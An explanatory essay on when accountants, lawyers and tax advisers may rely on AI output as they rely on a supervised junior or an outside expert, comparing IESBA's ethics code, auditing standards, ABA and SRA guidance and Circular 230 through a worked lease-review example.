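# When it is reasonable to rely on an AI system as one relies on a supervised human expert

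## Where the question comes from and what relying on people requires

Accountants, lawyers, doctors and engineers routinely put their names to other people's work. An audit partner signs an opinion that rests on a team's work, and a senior doctor answers for what a trainee did on the ward. Each profession has rules, some written and some customary, about how much care makes this reasonable. AI systems now do some of this work, so the professions have to decide whether a person may rely on an AI system as one relies on a supervised human expert, and after what checks. Accountancy is a convenient place to start because its standard-setters have written fairly detailed rules on relying on other people's work, and because some technologists asked them almost this question in 2022.

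A company that rents 1,000 shops, warehouses and offices has to show in its accounts what it owes under the leases, and its auditor has to check those figures against the contracts. For each lease, someone must compare the start date, length, payments and any renewal options in the contract with the company's own schedule. A missed renewal option can leave years of rent out of the reported debt. An audit manager assigns the review and later signs it off, which means she takes responsibility for it by name. She has no time to read all 1,000 contracts herself, so she might give them to a second-year junior, who would take several weeks, or to an AI system, which would finish overnight. What does she need to know or do before she signs, and does the answer depend on which of them read the contracts?

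### The question in the 2022 report

The example is close to practice. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international code of ethics, has a technology working group that reported that audit firms use AI to extract key details from leases, among other tasks (IESBA, 2022). For the report, the group spent two years asking people inside and outside the profession how technology was changing accountants' work and whether the code still suited it.

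IESBA's *Potential Ethics Impact on the Behavior of Professional Accountants*, a chapter on objectivity also published separately, raises the question of reliance under the heading "Over-reliance". As analytical tools and digital assistants were becoming common and improving, some of the people the group consulted, particularly technologists, wondered when an accountant may stop studying how a tool works and "simply place trust in the system". They saw a parallel between relying on a digital tool and relying on a supervised human staff member, and so proposed that accountants deciding how far to trust a tool should apply "the same threshold" that the code sets for relying on other people's work.

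Some stakeholders noted that distrust of technology has to do with whether anyone can explain the decisions or outputs of autonomous and intelligent systems. They expected the issue to grow with advances in "cognitive AI", the report's phrase for more advanced and autonomous AI. If the junior records no renewal option for a lease, the manager can ask him why, but she loses this ordinary means of supervising if nobody can give her a usable answer about the system's entry.

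These are stakeholders' views, and the chapter carries a notice that it is not an official pronouncement of IESBA. According to IESBA, the working group sent its notes of each meeting to the people it had interviewed so that they could confirm the main points, then pooled the comments without attributing them. A reader therefore cannot tell how many technologists held the view or which tools they had in mind. The tools were probably modest, since the report appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stakeholders were telling the group that organisations had adopted AI more slowly than expected. The passage is weak evidence of what the profession thought, and is more useful as a short argument that anyone can test against more capable systems.

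The working group instead recommended guidance under which an accountant, before relying on a machine-learning tool, would make sure that it is explainable, meaning that she can reasonably understand the rationale for its decisions. She need not be able to explain the tool herself, but she should have access to someone who can, and should understand enough to be comfortable with the inputs, the processing and the outputs. Elsewhere in the report, stakeholders thought that an accountant may still reasonably rely on a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, if she understands the controls over the data that go in, over changes to the system and over the analysis of what comes out. The report therefore contains at least three answers: treat the tool like other people's work, require it to be explainable, or understand the controls around it. In 2023 the board added separate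 provisions for technology to the code.

The technologists' question of when one may stop learning about the system also received a partial answer. In the chapter on competence in IESBA's *Potential Ethics Impact on the Behavior of Professional Accountants*, stakeholders described "sufficient" competence as knowing enough about a technology to ask IT professionals appropriate questions and understand the replies, to have confidence in what the tool is doing, and to justify using it and its outputs. They conceded that nobody could practicably set one level for all technologies and roles. Their description suggests that the lease manager may stop learning when she could defend her use of the system to somebody who challenged it, but it does not specify how much evidence she would need.

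### Reliance, trust and three related terms

Some of the disagreement comes from people using several of these words loosely. To rely on someone or something is to act on the output without redoing the work. The manager relies on the junior if she reads thirty of his 1,000 entries and signs for all of them. The threshold for reliance is the set of conditions that must hold before she may reasonably do so. Trust is reliance plus the expectation that the other party will honour a commitment or answer for a failure, and some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trusted in this sense. The "trust" in the 2022 passage seems to mean only reliance. The technologists were asking when an accountant may stop investigating, and nothing in their question suggests that they thought a digital assistant could owe her anything.

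Verification means checking an output against something independent of the system that produced it. The manager can verify the entry for lease 412 by reading the renewal clause in the contract, but not by asking the same AI system whether it is sure, however confident the reply.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave a particular output. Stakeholders whose views IESBA reported said an accountant should be able to understand the output, assess whether it is reasonable and explain it, given its purpose, either unaided or with a technology expert who explains the system to her. Being able to explain an output is different from being able to verify it. The manager can confirm that lease 412 has a renewal option without knowing how the system found it. She can also follow a clear explanation of how the system handles renewal clauses even when the entry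 in front of her is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A manager shows it if she notices the words "the tenant may extend" in a contract, sees "no option" in the system's record, and leaves the record unchanged. Stakeholders told the working group that people increasingly just decide that the machine is correct. They thought staff who had never prepared a report by hand would be worse at spotting unreasonable results in an automatic one, and that even experienced staff would stop noticing errors and omissions if they received such reports regularly enough. These are impressions from interviews, not measurements, but they describe how people can review a report without catching its errors.

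### What the code asks about other people

The notes to IESBA's report reproduce the threshold that the technologists wanted to borrow, as it was worded at the time. An accountant deciding "whether reliance on others is reasonable" should consider the other individual or organisation's reputation, expertise and available resources, and whether the individual is subject to applicable professional and ethics standards. The accountant might learn these things from prior association with them or by consulting others.

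The current text keeps the same factors. The Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued its version in *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025). An accountant who intends to use the work of others, inside or outside her organisation, must use professional judgment to decide what steps, "if any", are appropriate. The paragraph concerns accountants who prepare information for their employer, so it would apply most directly to a manager in the company's own finance department who needed the same 1,000 leases reviewed.

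The factors are easy to assess for the junior. He has passed most of his examinations and worked on leases last year, which is evidence of expertise. Two other managers call him careful, if slow. His resources are several weeks, a full set of contracts and amendments, and a colleague to ask when a clause is odd. He has registered with a professional institute that can discipline him. The manager knows some of this from working with him and learned the rest by asking.

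The code offers considerations for judgment rather than a measurable threshold, and two careful managers could weigh them differently. More important, every factor concerns the person or organisation rather than the piece of work. The manager infers the quality of entries she has not read from facts about whoever made them. That inference depends on some regularities about people: training in one kind of contract usually carries over to similar contracts, colleagues notice sloppy work and talk about it, and someone with a licence to lose has a reason to take care and to admit doubt. Expertise and resources bear on whether the junior can do the work well, while professional standards bear partly on whether he has reason to. A tool could be highly capable without having any such reason.

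### Directing a junior, using a peer, using an expert

"The work of others" covers relations that auditors handle differently. A manager may direct and review a junior, use the work of a peer in another firm, or use the work of an expert in a field she does not know. The auditing standards specify what the auditor must check in each case.

*AS 1201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, sets the American rules for supervising the junior. The supervisor first tells him the objectives of the work, the procedures he is to perform and anything about the company that could affect them. In the lease review, she might warn him that the company changed its standard contract five years ago and moved the renewal clause to an appendix. She also tells him to bring significant issues to her. She then checks whether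 he performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. How much supervision he needs depends on the company's size and complexity, the task, the risk of material misstatement (an error big enough to matter to readers of the accounts) and his knowledge, skill and ability.

Here the supervisor checks the process and the output, and considers the person mainly to decide how much to check. A junior with a strong record gets a lighter review, but still gets one. The relation also depends on two other conditions. The junior has a duty to raise disagreements and concerns, so the supervisor does not rely entirely on what she happens to notice. The supervisor can also do the work herself, usually because she once did. Stakeholders in the chapter on competence worried that this ability could be lost. IESBA reported their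 concern that as automation takes over the tasks on which juniors used to learn, it may leave a gap in the "basics" and in people's readiness to oversee autonomous systems. If they are right, there will be fewer competent supervisors at a time when more supervision is needed.

A peer is different because the manager's firm could do the work but is not there to watch it. Suppose a second firm audits 300 of the leases, which belong to a Brazilian subsidiary. Under the same American standard, the lead auditor tells the second firm in writing what to do, which risks to look for and how large an error is tolerable. It reviews the second firm's written plan and decides whether the procedures need changing. Afterwards it obtains written affirmation that the second firm followed the instructions, with an explanation of any departure. It also reviews specified documents and decides whether anyone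 needs to gather more evidence. A summary of the rules by the SEC, the American securities regulator, mentions a further affirmation that the second firm's staff have the knowledge, skill and ability for their tasks. So the lead auditor checks the people largely through their firm's word, the process through plans and affirmations, and the output through selected documents.

A lead auditor can also divide responsibility for an audit with another accounting firm. PCAOB's *AS 1206* covers this uncommon arrangement. CPA Practice Advisor reported that in these audits the lead auditor does not supervise the other firm's work and refers to that firm in the audit report. The lead auditor gives up supervision only where the other firm takes responsibility for its part.

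When a manager relies on an expert, she cannot do the work herself. Suppose foreign law governs forty of the leases and she needs a property lawyer to determine whether the tenant is bound to renew. Under *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019), the British version of the international standard, issued by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, the auditor evaluates whether the expert has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity. The evidence can come from the expert's previous work, other auditors who know the expert, qualifications and professional membership, or published writing. The expert's competence has to match the matter at hand. In the standard's example, an actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions.

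Besides judging the person, the auditor must understand the field well enough to set the task and evaluate the answer. She then asks whether the findings are relevant, reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, whether the significant assumptions and methods suit the circumstances, and whether the important source data are relevant, complete and accurate. She can question the expert, read the working papers, reperform calculations, confirm facts with third parties or consult another expert. In the lease case she cannot judge the foreign law, but she can check whether the lawyer read the current version of each contract and whether the opinion fits the company's habit of renewing. If the work is inadequate, she agrees further work with the expert or performs other procedures. If it is adequate, she may accept the findings as evidence, though her firm keeps sole responsibility for the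 audit opinion. IAASB (2026), the international auditing board's amended text, keeps the earlier considerations about risk, significance and past experience with the expert, and adds one about whether the relevant ethical requirements include provisions on using an expert. The ethics code now has separate provisions for external experts, which do not apply to people who work under the accountant's direction, supervision and review.

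The technologists' proposal conflates these relations. They compared the tool with a supervised staff member but applied the code's factors for relying on other people's work in general. Under those factors alone, a manager might decide that a junior's reputation and training were enough and take no further step. Under the supervision standard, she must also review the junior's work. "The same threshold as for people" can therefore be lenient or demanding, and its defenders have to say which relation they mean.

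The AI system in the lease example does not settle the choice for them, because it resembles both a junior and a peer firm. The manager could check its entry for any single English lease by reading the lease, as she could with a junior's work, but a vendor built and tested the system out of her sight. Peer firms, however, hand over written plans and documents. According to the stakeholders whom IESBA consulted, developers generally do not release their source code or the details of their quality assessments, and smaller firms have little bargaining power to obtain them. For leases in languages she cannot read, the manager relies on the system roughly as she relies on the foreign lawyer. The same stakeholders also pointed to a difference of scale that applies to all of these comparisons. One staff member's mistake on one client may have few lasting effects, while an untested technology can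 put defects into the work for many clients before anyone catches them.

### Five positions

One view is that the manager should ask the same questions about the AI system as she would about anyone else whose work she uses, and may rely on it when the answers are as good. Advocates of a separate test reply that a tool has no career or licence to lose, so she needs conditions written for technology. A stricter view is that she should accept no entry until someone has checked it against the contract, whatever the system's reputation. Others say she can rely on the system but cannot trust it, because it cannot honour a commitment or answer for a failure, and they conclude that a person must do so in its place. Finally, some would borrow entrustment from the training of doctors. Once the system had shown competence at one defined task, such as recording payment dates, the manager would supervise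 it less on that task but review its work on renewal clauses as closely as before.

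## The case for applying the same threshold

On the parity view, the lease manager should decide whether to rely on the AI system by using the test she already applies to the junior. Advocates of this view should use the stricter version of that test, from the supervision standards, which requires her to consider who did the work and also to review it. A vendor's reputation alone would never be enough, just as a junior's is not.

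The argument is that the threshold exists to protect readers of the accounts, who lose the same amount from several missing years of rent whether a person or a program overlooked the renewal option. If the manager would sign for the junior's complete set of 1,000 entries, refusing the system's complete set, with equally good evidence that it is accurate, would protect nobody. A stricter rule for machines could also do harm. If the junior would miss thirty renewal options and the system ten, giving the work to the junior because of that rule would put twenty more errors into the accounts. Applying the same threshold also rules out leniency, so a manager who reads thirty of a careful junior's entries can't justify reading none of the system's because the software was expensive.

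Critics answer that the evidence about an AI system is never as good as the evidence about a junior, since the manager knows far more about how juniors go wrong. Advocates can agree without adopting a separate rule for machines. They can say that the manager should check much more of the system's work until she knows it, as she would with a junior she has never met.

### The argument from a double standard

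The manager can ask the junior why he recorded no renewal option for lease 412, and many people think a system that cannot answer the same question is unfit for professional work. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, replied that such critics may hold machines to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. Roughly, their argument is that experts often cannot report in full how they reached a judgment. An experienced auditor may sense that a lease is odd before she can say why, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be a tidy reconstruction, yet professions rely on such people. Reliance can therefore be reasonable without a full account of how a judgment was reached, and anyone who requires one from machines needs to justify the difference. Zerilli and colleagues still thought designers should aim for the kind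 of explanation people give one another, which gives reasons for a decision and need not describe a system's internal workings.

The philosopher Alex John London reached a similar conclusion from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good evidence that the drugs worked, which London thought mattered more than knowing how. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, he would prioritize tested accuracy over explanation and use each AI system only for the tasks on which it had passed the tests.

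These arguments remove an objection to relying on AI, but they do not give the manager a reason to rely on it. They also understate how useful a partial explanation can be. If the junior says he had the contract for lease 412 but not the amendment, the manager can find the amendment, even though the junior cannot describe how he reads English. Experiments are needed to determine whether a system's explanations help reviewers in the same way. London's comparison has a further weakness, because aspirin is the same chemical from year to year, whereas a vendor can change its model between audits.

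### What regulators of lawyers have written

Lawyers have gone further than accountants in applying rules about assistants to AI. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most states adapt, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in 2024. It warned that a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence (Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares, 2025, *Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum*). The appropriate degree depends on the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many contracts first checks the tool's summaries of a subset, and may be able to rely on the rest if those are accurate.

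The manager does much the same when she reads thirty of the junior's entries. The ABA's example doesn't specify the size of the subset. A random thirty of the 1,000 entries will contain no errors about 54% of the time if twenty entries are wrong, and about 6% of the time if ninety are. These figures are the same for the junior and the system, which fits the parity view, but thirty clean entries justify little reliance on either by themselves. A manager who signs after reading them is also relying on what else she knows about the junior, such as his examinations and his habit of bringing odd clauses to her. To meet the same threshold with the system, she needs something equivalent, such as good test results, or a much larger sample.

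In the passages Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares quote, the ABA bases the duty to check on Rule 1.1 of its model rules, which requires competence. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise nonlawyers, and a New York State Bar Association task force applied it to AI by treating the tool as the nonlawyer. This is close to what the technologists proposed to the accountants.

But treating an AI system like a nonlawyer assistant limits what a lawyer can use it for. Under Rule 1.1, a lawyer who does not know a field may learn it or bring in another lawyer who does. A nonlawyer cannot fill that gap, so Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares argue that a lawyer who uses AI for legal research must have or acquire the expertise to judge the result herself. Checking the citations would not reveal an adverse case or a defence that the system left out. They wonder how much time the tool then saves. If they are right,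 the manager could rely on the system only as she relies on the junior, using it on English leases that she can read but not in place of the property lawyer for the forty leases under foreign law.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, revised its supervision guidance in June 2026. The SRA (2026) was responding mainly to a Court of Appeal judgment on which litigation tasks unqualified staff may perform, but it also expanded its guidance to firms on AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law*. The SRA's *Effective supervision* covers AI in two short paragraphs, under which firms should decide for themselves how to supervise "AI assisted or AI generated work" effectively and should give outputs "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised person keeps ultimate responsibility.

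The passage contains no procedure, and the SRA states that the guidance as a whole creates no new requirements. It matters to the parity view because the SRA put it among rules written for people. Under those rules, the amount of checking depends on the risk to the client, the judgment the work requires and the competence of the person doing it, so a trainee needs more checking than someone with a long record of doing similar work well. A small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work, if it includes work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at. The SRA does not accept a small sample for high-risk work done in volume, even if the firm says nobody has time to see every file. A parity advocate would apply these rules unchanged to the lease system.

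The SRA's wording is a little more cautious than that, since it refers to supervising work that AI produced, not supervising the AI. It was less careful in a Risk Outlook report, quoted in Legal Futures' *SRA*, where it told firms to "supervise AI systems, and staff use of them".

In August 2026 the regulator followed with a warning notice, the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), which begins to treat people and AI tools differently. A solicitor who puts false citations before a court cannot defend herself by blaming an AI tool. A solicitor who supervises juniors may also be in breach if their false citations reach the court "without adequate review and/or supervision". This wording leaves some room to excuse a solicitor who supervised a junior properly, but the notice has no similar wording for one who supervised an AI tool just as well.

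### Four verbs in an American tax rule

The US Treasury Department's Circular 230, which governs the accountants, lawyers and others who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service, sets out conditions for reasonable reliance on another person's work. Section 10.22(a), as published in the eCFR, requires due diligence in preparing tax returns and in determining whether statements to the Treasury and to clients are correct. Under paragraph (b), a practitioner who relies on another person's work is presumed to have been diligent if she "used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training, and evaluating the person". How much care is reasonable depends partly on how the two work together. The rule's wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *Diligence as to accuracy*, has applied since 12 June 2014. Separate sections on tax returns and written advice modify the presumption.

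All four verbs describe what the practitioner does, and none requires the person relied on to explain how he reached his conclusions. That makes the rule a good test of the parity view. Suppose a tax adviser uses the lease review to work out how much rent the company may deduct, which means separating rent from refundable deposits.

Engaging the AI system would mean choosing a product fit for this task. The adviser could ask the vendor how the system performed on commercial leases with known answers, and settle in the contract where the client's documents go and whether the vendor may train on them. A firm can do this carefully and keep a record of it. But while a human assistant remains the person the adviser interviewed, a vendor may replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. The adviser would need to learn of each replacement and vet the product again.

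Some methods of supervising people also work for an AI system. The adviser can give it written instructions, reserve certain clauses for a human reader, and sample the entries, including those the system did not flag as doubtful. But supervising people also depends on what they bring to the supervisor. The SRA expects supervision always to include some direct discussion, and advises those under supervision to flag problems in good time. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, who heads a committee of the Italian association of AI professionals, describes how AI falls short in this respect. A junior's research note usually shows where he is unsure, in a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, while an AI draft tends to read as finished. Developers can make a system list doubtful leases, but the adviser would then have to test whether the errors are on the list.

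The rule fits worst on training, since the word only loosely describes what the adviser can do with the system. The vendor trained the model before she saw it, so she can only give it instructions and worked examples, and teach the staff who use it. When she corrects the junior on one lease, he will probably get the next one right, and he may recognise the same point in a differently worded contract. A correction to the system lasts only as long as it stays in the instructions or in some stored memory, and she can discover how far it extends only by trying other contracts. However, an instruction that works applies to all 1,000 leases by the next morning without being repeated.

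An AI system is easier to evaluate than a person. The adviser could run the system on 500 leases that people have already checked by hand, compare every entry, count the errors by type of clause and repeat the test after each update. Testing a junior this way would be impractical. The results would apply only to the version she tested and to similar leases, but within those limits she would know more about the system's errors than most supervisors know about their staff's.

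### Whether a language model can be supervised

Whether such an adviser could claim the presumption depends on what "person" means in the regulation. Pramod Kumar Siva, an international tax practitioner, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) that she could not, because a large language model is not a person whom anyone can supervise in the regulation's sense. He notes that Circular 230 does not mention generative AI, and proposes that the Treasury declare the defence in section 10.22(b) unavailable for it. In his view, this would make practitioners strictly liable for submitting legal authorities that an AI system invented, however careful they had been. He would also treat any AI-generated legal content that nobody had manually confirmed as a breach of the duty of diligence.

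Siva has other arguments besides the dictionary definition. "AI is not supervised; it is prompted," he writes, and it neither learns from correction as an associate does nor owes anyone loyalty. A language model that fails can produce a plausible falsehood, while a broken calculator displays an error message. Like the stakeholders IESBA consulted, he worries about scale, because one system can generate thousands of erroneous tax positions at once. Checking that a case exists is clerical work, and a person who leaves it to a machine before signing cannot call her reliance on the machine professional judgment.

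The parity advocate should probably concede that the presumption in the 2014 text covers only reliance on people. The drafters had people in mind, and an adviser would be taking a risk if she told the Internal Revenue Service that she had trained her software. The concession matters less than it seems, because paragraph (a) still requires only due diligence. An adviser who chose the system with care, tested it and sampled its work could try to show that she had been diligent without the presumption. Denying her the presumption therefore would not make her strictly liable, and the Treasury would have to impose strict liability separately.

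There is less to argue about with invented authorities. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, and a sensible supervisor would insist on it for a junior's brief as well. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal appeals court declined in February 2026 to write a special rule for AI because existing doctrine already required accuracy and verification. This is more or less what one would expect if the same threshold applied. The advocate objects only to Siva's wider demand to confirm everything manually, which would stop the lease manager from checking just a sample, even though the ABA's contract example seems to allow that.

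The remark about prompting is partly right. A prompt can convey the instructions that the American auditing standard requires, and a reviewer can check the work, but the junior's duty to speak up is missing.

People can also spread an error widely. In one of the fictional cases in the SRA's guidance, six paralegals use a template to advise clients on new leases. The developer changes its standard lease terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals do not realise that they should also read the leases. The supervising partner looks at their work only when one of them asks for help, so the error continues for more than five years and the firm pays a £15,000 fine. Routine sampling that included files nobody had asked about would have had a good chance of exposing it. This answers the concern about scale for a single firm, but less well for a model that many firms use, because one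 partner's sampling would not alert the other firms.

Patron's advice to supervisors offers some support from practice for applying the same threshold to AI and human experts. He thinks the closeness of a review should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, whichever program helped with the work. Supervisors should read a routine draft as they would a junior's, and look most closely at work in which AI has shaped the legal reasoning.

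### What law professors preferred

The parity view would matter little in practice if AI work were plainly worse than human work. Some of the best evidence on expert judgment in law comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited all sixty American professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular casebook, and sixteen, from fourteen law schools, took part. The professors submitted questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose forty: ten about a case or statute, ten about doctrine, ten about how the law applies to invented facts, and ten about policy. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others, without research and with about three minutes of writing per answer.

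Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same forty questions at similar length. Gemini is a general model, and NotebookLM is a product built largely on it that had access to the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. In 2,918 comparisons collected in August 2025, they chose Gemini's answer over a professor's 75.92% of the time and NotebookLM's 74.75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers more often than not, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of human ones as harmful, though individual professors' rates ran from 1% to almost 40%.

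Comparing averages somewhat favors the AI systems, because weak professors lower the human average. Salinas and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength score and calculates the chance that one beats another as its score divided by the sum of both scores. Gemini ranked first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, but the difference between Gemini and that professor was not statistically significant. Longer answers did better, but the AI answers won more often than their length, structure and tone predicted.

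The professors in the study had no marking scheme, yet on the same pairs they agreed with one another more than a shared preference for AI answers would explain. The researchers inferred that the professors were applying a common, unwritten standard. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, says in Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* that AI met this "latent professional standard". It is harder to insist that an AI system spell out its criteria if experts judge one another's work by criteria they do not spell out.

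The experiment is less reassuring about training. Giving the AI access to the casebook, which was the closest the experiment came to teaching an assistant the firm's materials, did not help. NotebookLM ranked significantly below the plain model, and the researchers suggest that a long text may have distracted it.

To cover newer systems, they used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. It had matched the majority view of the professors about as often as the most representative professor did. It ranked every AI system above the human average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that on a Polish legal qualifying exam, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave AI-written answers much higher marks than the human examiners did, largely because it overrated their use of legal provisions and the flow of their logic. Llama-4 Maverick's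 agreement with sixteen professors on short answers does not rule out a similar fault on other tasks.

The main result should be applied cautiously to the adviser or the lease manager. The professors chose the answer they preferred and did not grade it for accuracy. The human answers were written quickly, whereas a junior has weeks, a complete file and colleagues to ask. The sample over-represents professors at the most prestigious schools, and nobody measured whether students learned more. Most importantly, experts read every answer in the study and could flag the harmful ones. The manager will read perhaps thirty of 1,000 entries, and she cannot tell from a low average rate of bad answers which of the other 970 are wrong.

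## The case for a separate test for technology

Advocates of a separate test doubt that the lease manager can learn much about an AI system's unread entries from facts about who produced the work. A junior who can read a lease can nearly always read an amendment to one, but a system might record 900 leases correctly and miss every renewal option in an appendix, and she could not predict this from the vendor's reputation. On this view, she would do better to find out which documents went into the system, how it was tested on leases like these, and whether the vendor has changed it since.

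A parity advocate can reach most of these questions by taking a broad view of what it means to evaluate an assistant. Writing them down separately has a practical purpose, because a manager given only questions about people will tend to ask only those. A large vendor with a good reputation and many engineers will do well on all of them, regardless of how its product handles appendices.

### What the board did with the parity proposal

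IESBA released the exposure draft *Proposed Technology-related Revisions to the Code* for public comment in 2022. The working group's report came out later that year, so the board was already revising the code when the technologists' suggestion appeared. Some respondents to the draft argued that using technology differs from using an expert, because a user can rely on an expert's qualifications and judgment but has to understand a technology's data and enough of how it works. This slightly overstates the difference, since an auditor who uses an expert must also look at the expert's data and methods. Still, the auditor can start from the expert's qualifications, which software doesn't have.

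IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code*, issued in April 2023, has one paragraph on using the work of others and a separate one on using the output of technology. These provisions took effect on 15 December 2024. IESBA intended them to cover any technology, including future technologies as far as possible.

Both paragraphs require accountants who prepare information for an employer to use professional judgment, and only the factors differ. Paragraph 220.8 A1 lists the technology factors for these accountants, and paragraph 320.11 A1 has a parallel list for accountants in public practice, such as the lease manager. The table compares the technology factors in 220.8 A1 with those for people.

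| Matter | Work of others | Output of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the work | Reputation and expertise of the individual or organisation | No matching factor |
| What they had to work with | Resources available to them | Appropriateness of the inputs, including data and users' decisions |
| Outside discipline | Whether the individual is subject to professional and ethics standards | No matching factor; the nearest are the employer's oversight of the technology, from design to upgrades, and controls over its use |
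| Experience | Prior association, or consulting others, as ways of learning the facts above | How the technology has performed for the accountant before, and whether people commonly accept it for such purposes |
| The task | No matching factor | Nature of the activity |
| Amount of reliance | No matching factor | Expected use of the output, or extent of reliance on it |
| Understanding | No matching factor | Whether the accountant, or an expert she can consult, is able to understand, use and explain the technology and its suitability for the purpose |
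| Testing | No matching factor | Whether there has been appropriate testing and evaluation for the purpose |

The technology factors do not include the vendor's reputation. Unavoidably, they also include nothing like a professional standard that the system itself could breach, so external oversight and controls have to make up for its absence. A junior has a duty to report a contract he cannot follow, but the system has no such duty, so the firm has to assign somebody to look for the contracts it could not follow.

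The factors for people have odder gaps. They don't cover the task, the extent of reliance or testing, although any sensible manager considers how much depends on the junior's entries. The auditing standards on supervision fill some of these gaps, so a parity advocate could say that about half of the technology factors are ordinary good supervision. The factors on updates, access and explanation remain peculiar to technology. For example, a manager is not expected to have an expert available who can explain how the junior works.

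The nature of the activity matters a good deal in the lease review. Copying payment dates is a different task from judging whether the company is reasonably certain to use a renewal option, a judgment that determines how many years of rent count as debt. Testing has to match the purpose, so a vendor's score on contracts in general would be weak evidence of how well the system handles retail leases with amendments. To assess the inputs, the manager would find out whether the client uploaded the amendments and whether a colleague told the system to skip short documents to save time. To assess the controls, she would find out who can change the system's instructions and who is notified when the vendor replaces the model.

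IESBA set no minimum standard for any of these factors, but it treats some shortcomings as threats to compliance with the code's ethical principles. Insufficient data, technology unsuited to the purpose, and an accountant with neither the expertise nor access to an expert are all examples of a "self-interest threat", a label that presumably reflects the temptation to use a convenient tool anyway. An accountant who identifies such a threat has to evaluate it and address it if it is too serious. A firm that builds a lease system on its own staff's judgment also creates a "self-review threat". If the manager wrote the rules by which the system recognises a renewal clause, any misunderstanding behind those rules will also affect her review of the output. A junior she trained might share the misunderstanding, but he could also read the accounting standard and disagree with her.

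Under the code, accountants in business are also to consider whether their position allows them to get the information they need, both when relying on people and when relying on technology. For example, if head office bought the lease system and will not share the test results, a junior member of the finance department may be unable to assess half of the technology factors. That is a reason to doubt whether she should use the output.

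### Recommendation B and the binding code

Recommendation B of IESBA's *Technology Working Group Final Phase 2 Report* goes further on explanation. It proposes that an accountant should make sure a machine-learning tool is explainable before relying on it, with an expert's help if necessary. The working group accepted that automating low-risk decisions may be the best commercial approach. But it argued that one wrong decision about a welfare programme, a diagnosis or the safety of a self-driving vehicle can do serious harm, so people must be able to oversee such decisions. It thought they could do this only if the system was "adequately explainable", and concluded that explainability matters more as the stakes rise.

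The argument is weakest in claiming that oversight is impossible without explanation. The manager can oversee an entry about an English lease by reading the lease. The claim is much stronger when no document contains the answer. If a system estimates how many of a bank's borrowers will default over the next five years, the accounts will be long out of date by the time the facts are known, so the reasons for the estimate are much of the evidence a reviewer has. The group's argument therefore holds best for the subset of high-stakes outputs that nobody can verify in time.

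Recommendation B also differs from the binding code in three ways. First, the group left open whether the recommendation's content should go into the code or into non-binding guidance. Second, the recommendation makes explainability a condition for relying on the tool, while the code treats the ability to explain as one of eight factors, so strong testing and controls might outweigh poor explainability. Third, the recommendation concerns the rationale for the tool's decisions, while the code's factor concerns the technology and whether it suits the purpose.

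The last difference is between understanding the technology and knowing the reason for a particular result. Suppose a data scientist at the firm tells the manager that the system is a language model, that it reads each contract in sections, and that on 500 test leases it made nearly all its mistakes where an amendment changed the original terms. The manager then understands the technology rather well and can explain why it suits simple leases better than amended ones. She still doesn't know why it recorded no option for lease 412. The scientist's account goes a long way towards meeting the code's factor, but Recommendation B, read strictly, requires something closer to the reason for that result.

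The group may not have intended the strict reading. In the same report, it proposed that accountants tell a company's directors about technology risks, including any "limitations in understanding or explaining the technology". This advice makes sense only if accountants sometimes use tools they cannot fully explain. The two recommendations are consistent if higher-stakes work requires a fuller explanation. But then Recommendation B is close to the code's own approach, and the manager has to decide how much explanation is enough.

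### What the July 2026 guidance adds

In July 2026 IESBA's staff published *Emerging Technologies: A Characteristics-Based Approach to Ethical Considerations for Professional Accountants*. IESBA (2026) presented it as staff thought leadership, so it does not amend the code. The staff organised much of it around seven characteristics that might create ethical problems, hoping these would go out of date more slowly than advice about particular products.

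ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026), a summary from the English chartered accountants' institute, defines seven features of technology. Opacity makes it harder to spot errors and assumptions built into a system. Non-determinism means that identical inputs may produce different outputs. Data dependence means that the quality of the output depends on the quality of the data. Perpetual adaptivity means that a system may change its behaviour in response to feedback or new conditions. The other three are autonomy, scalability and speed.

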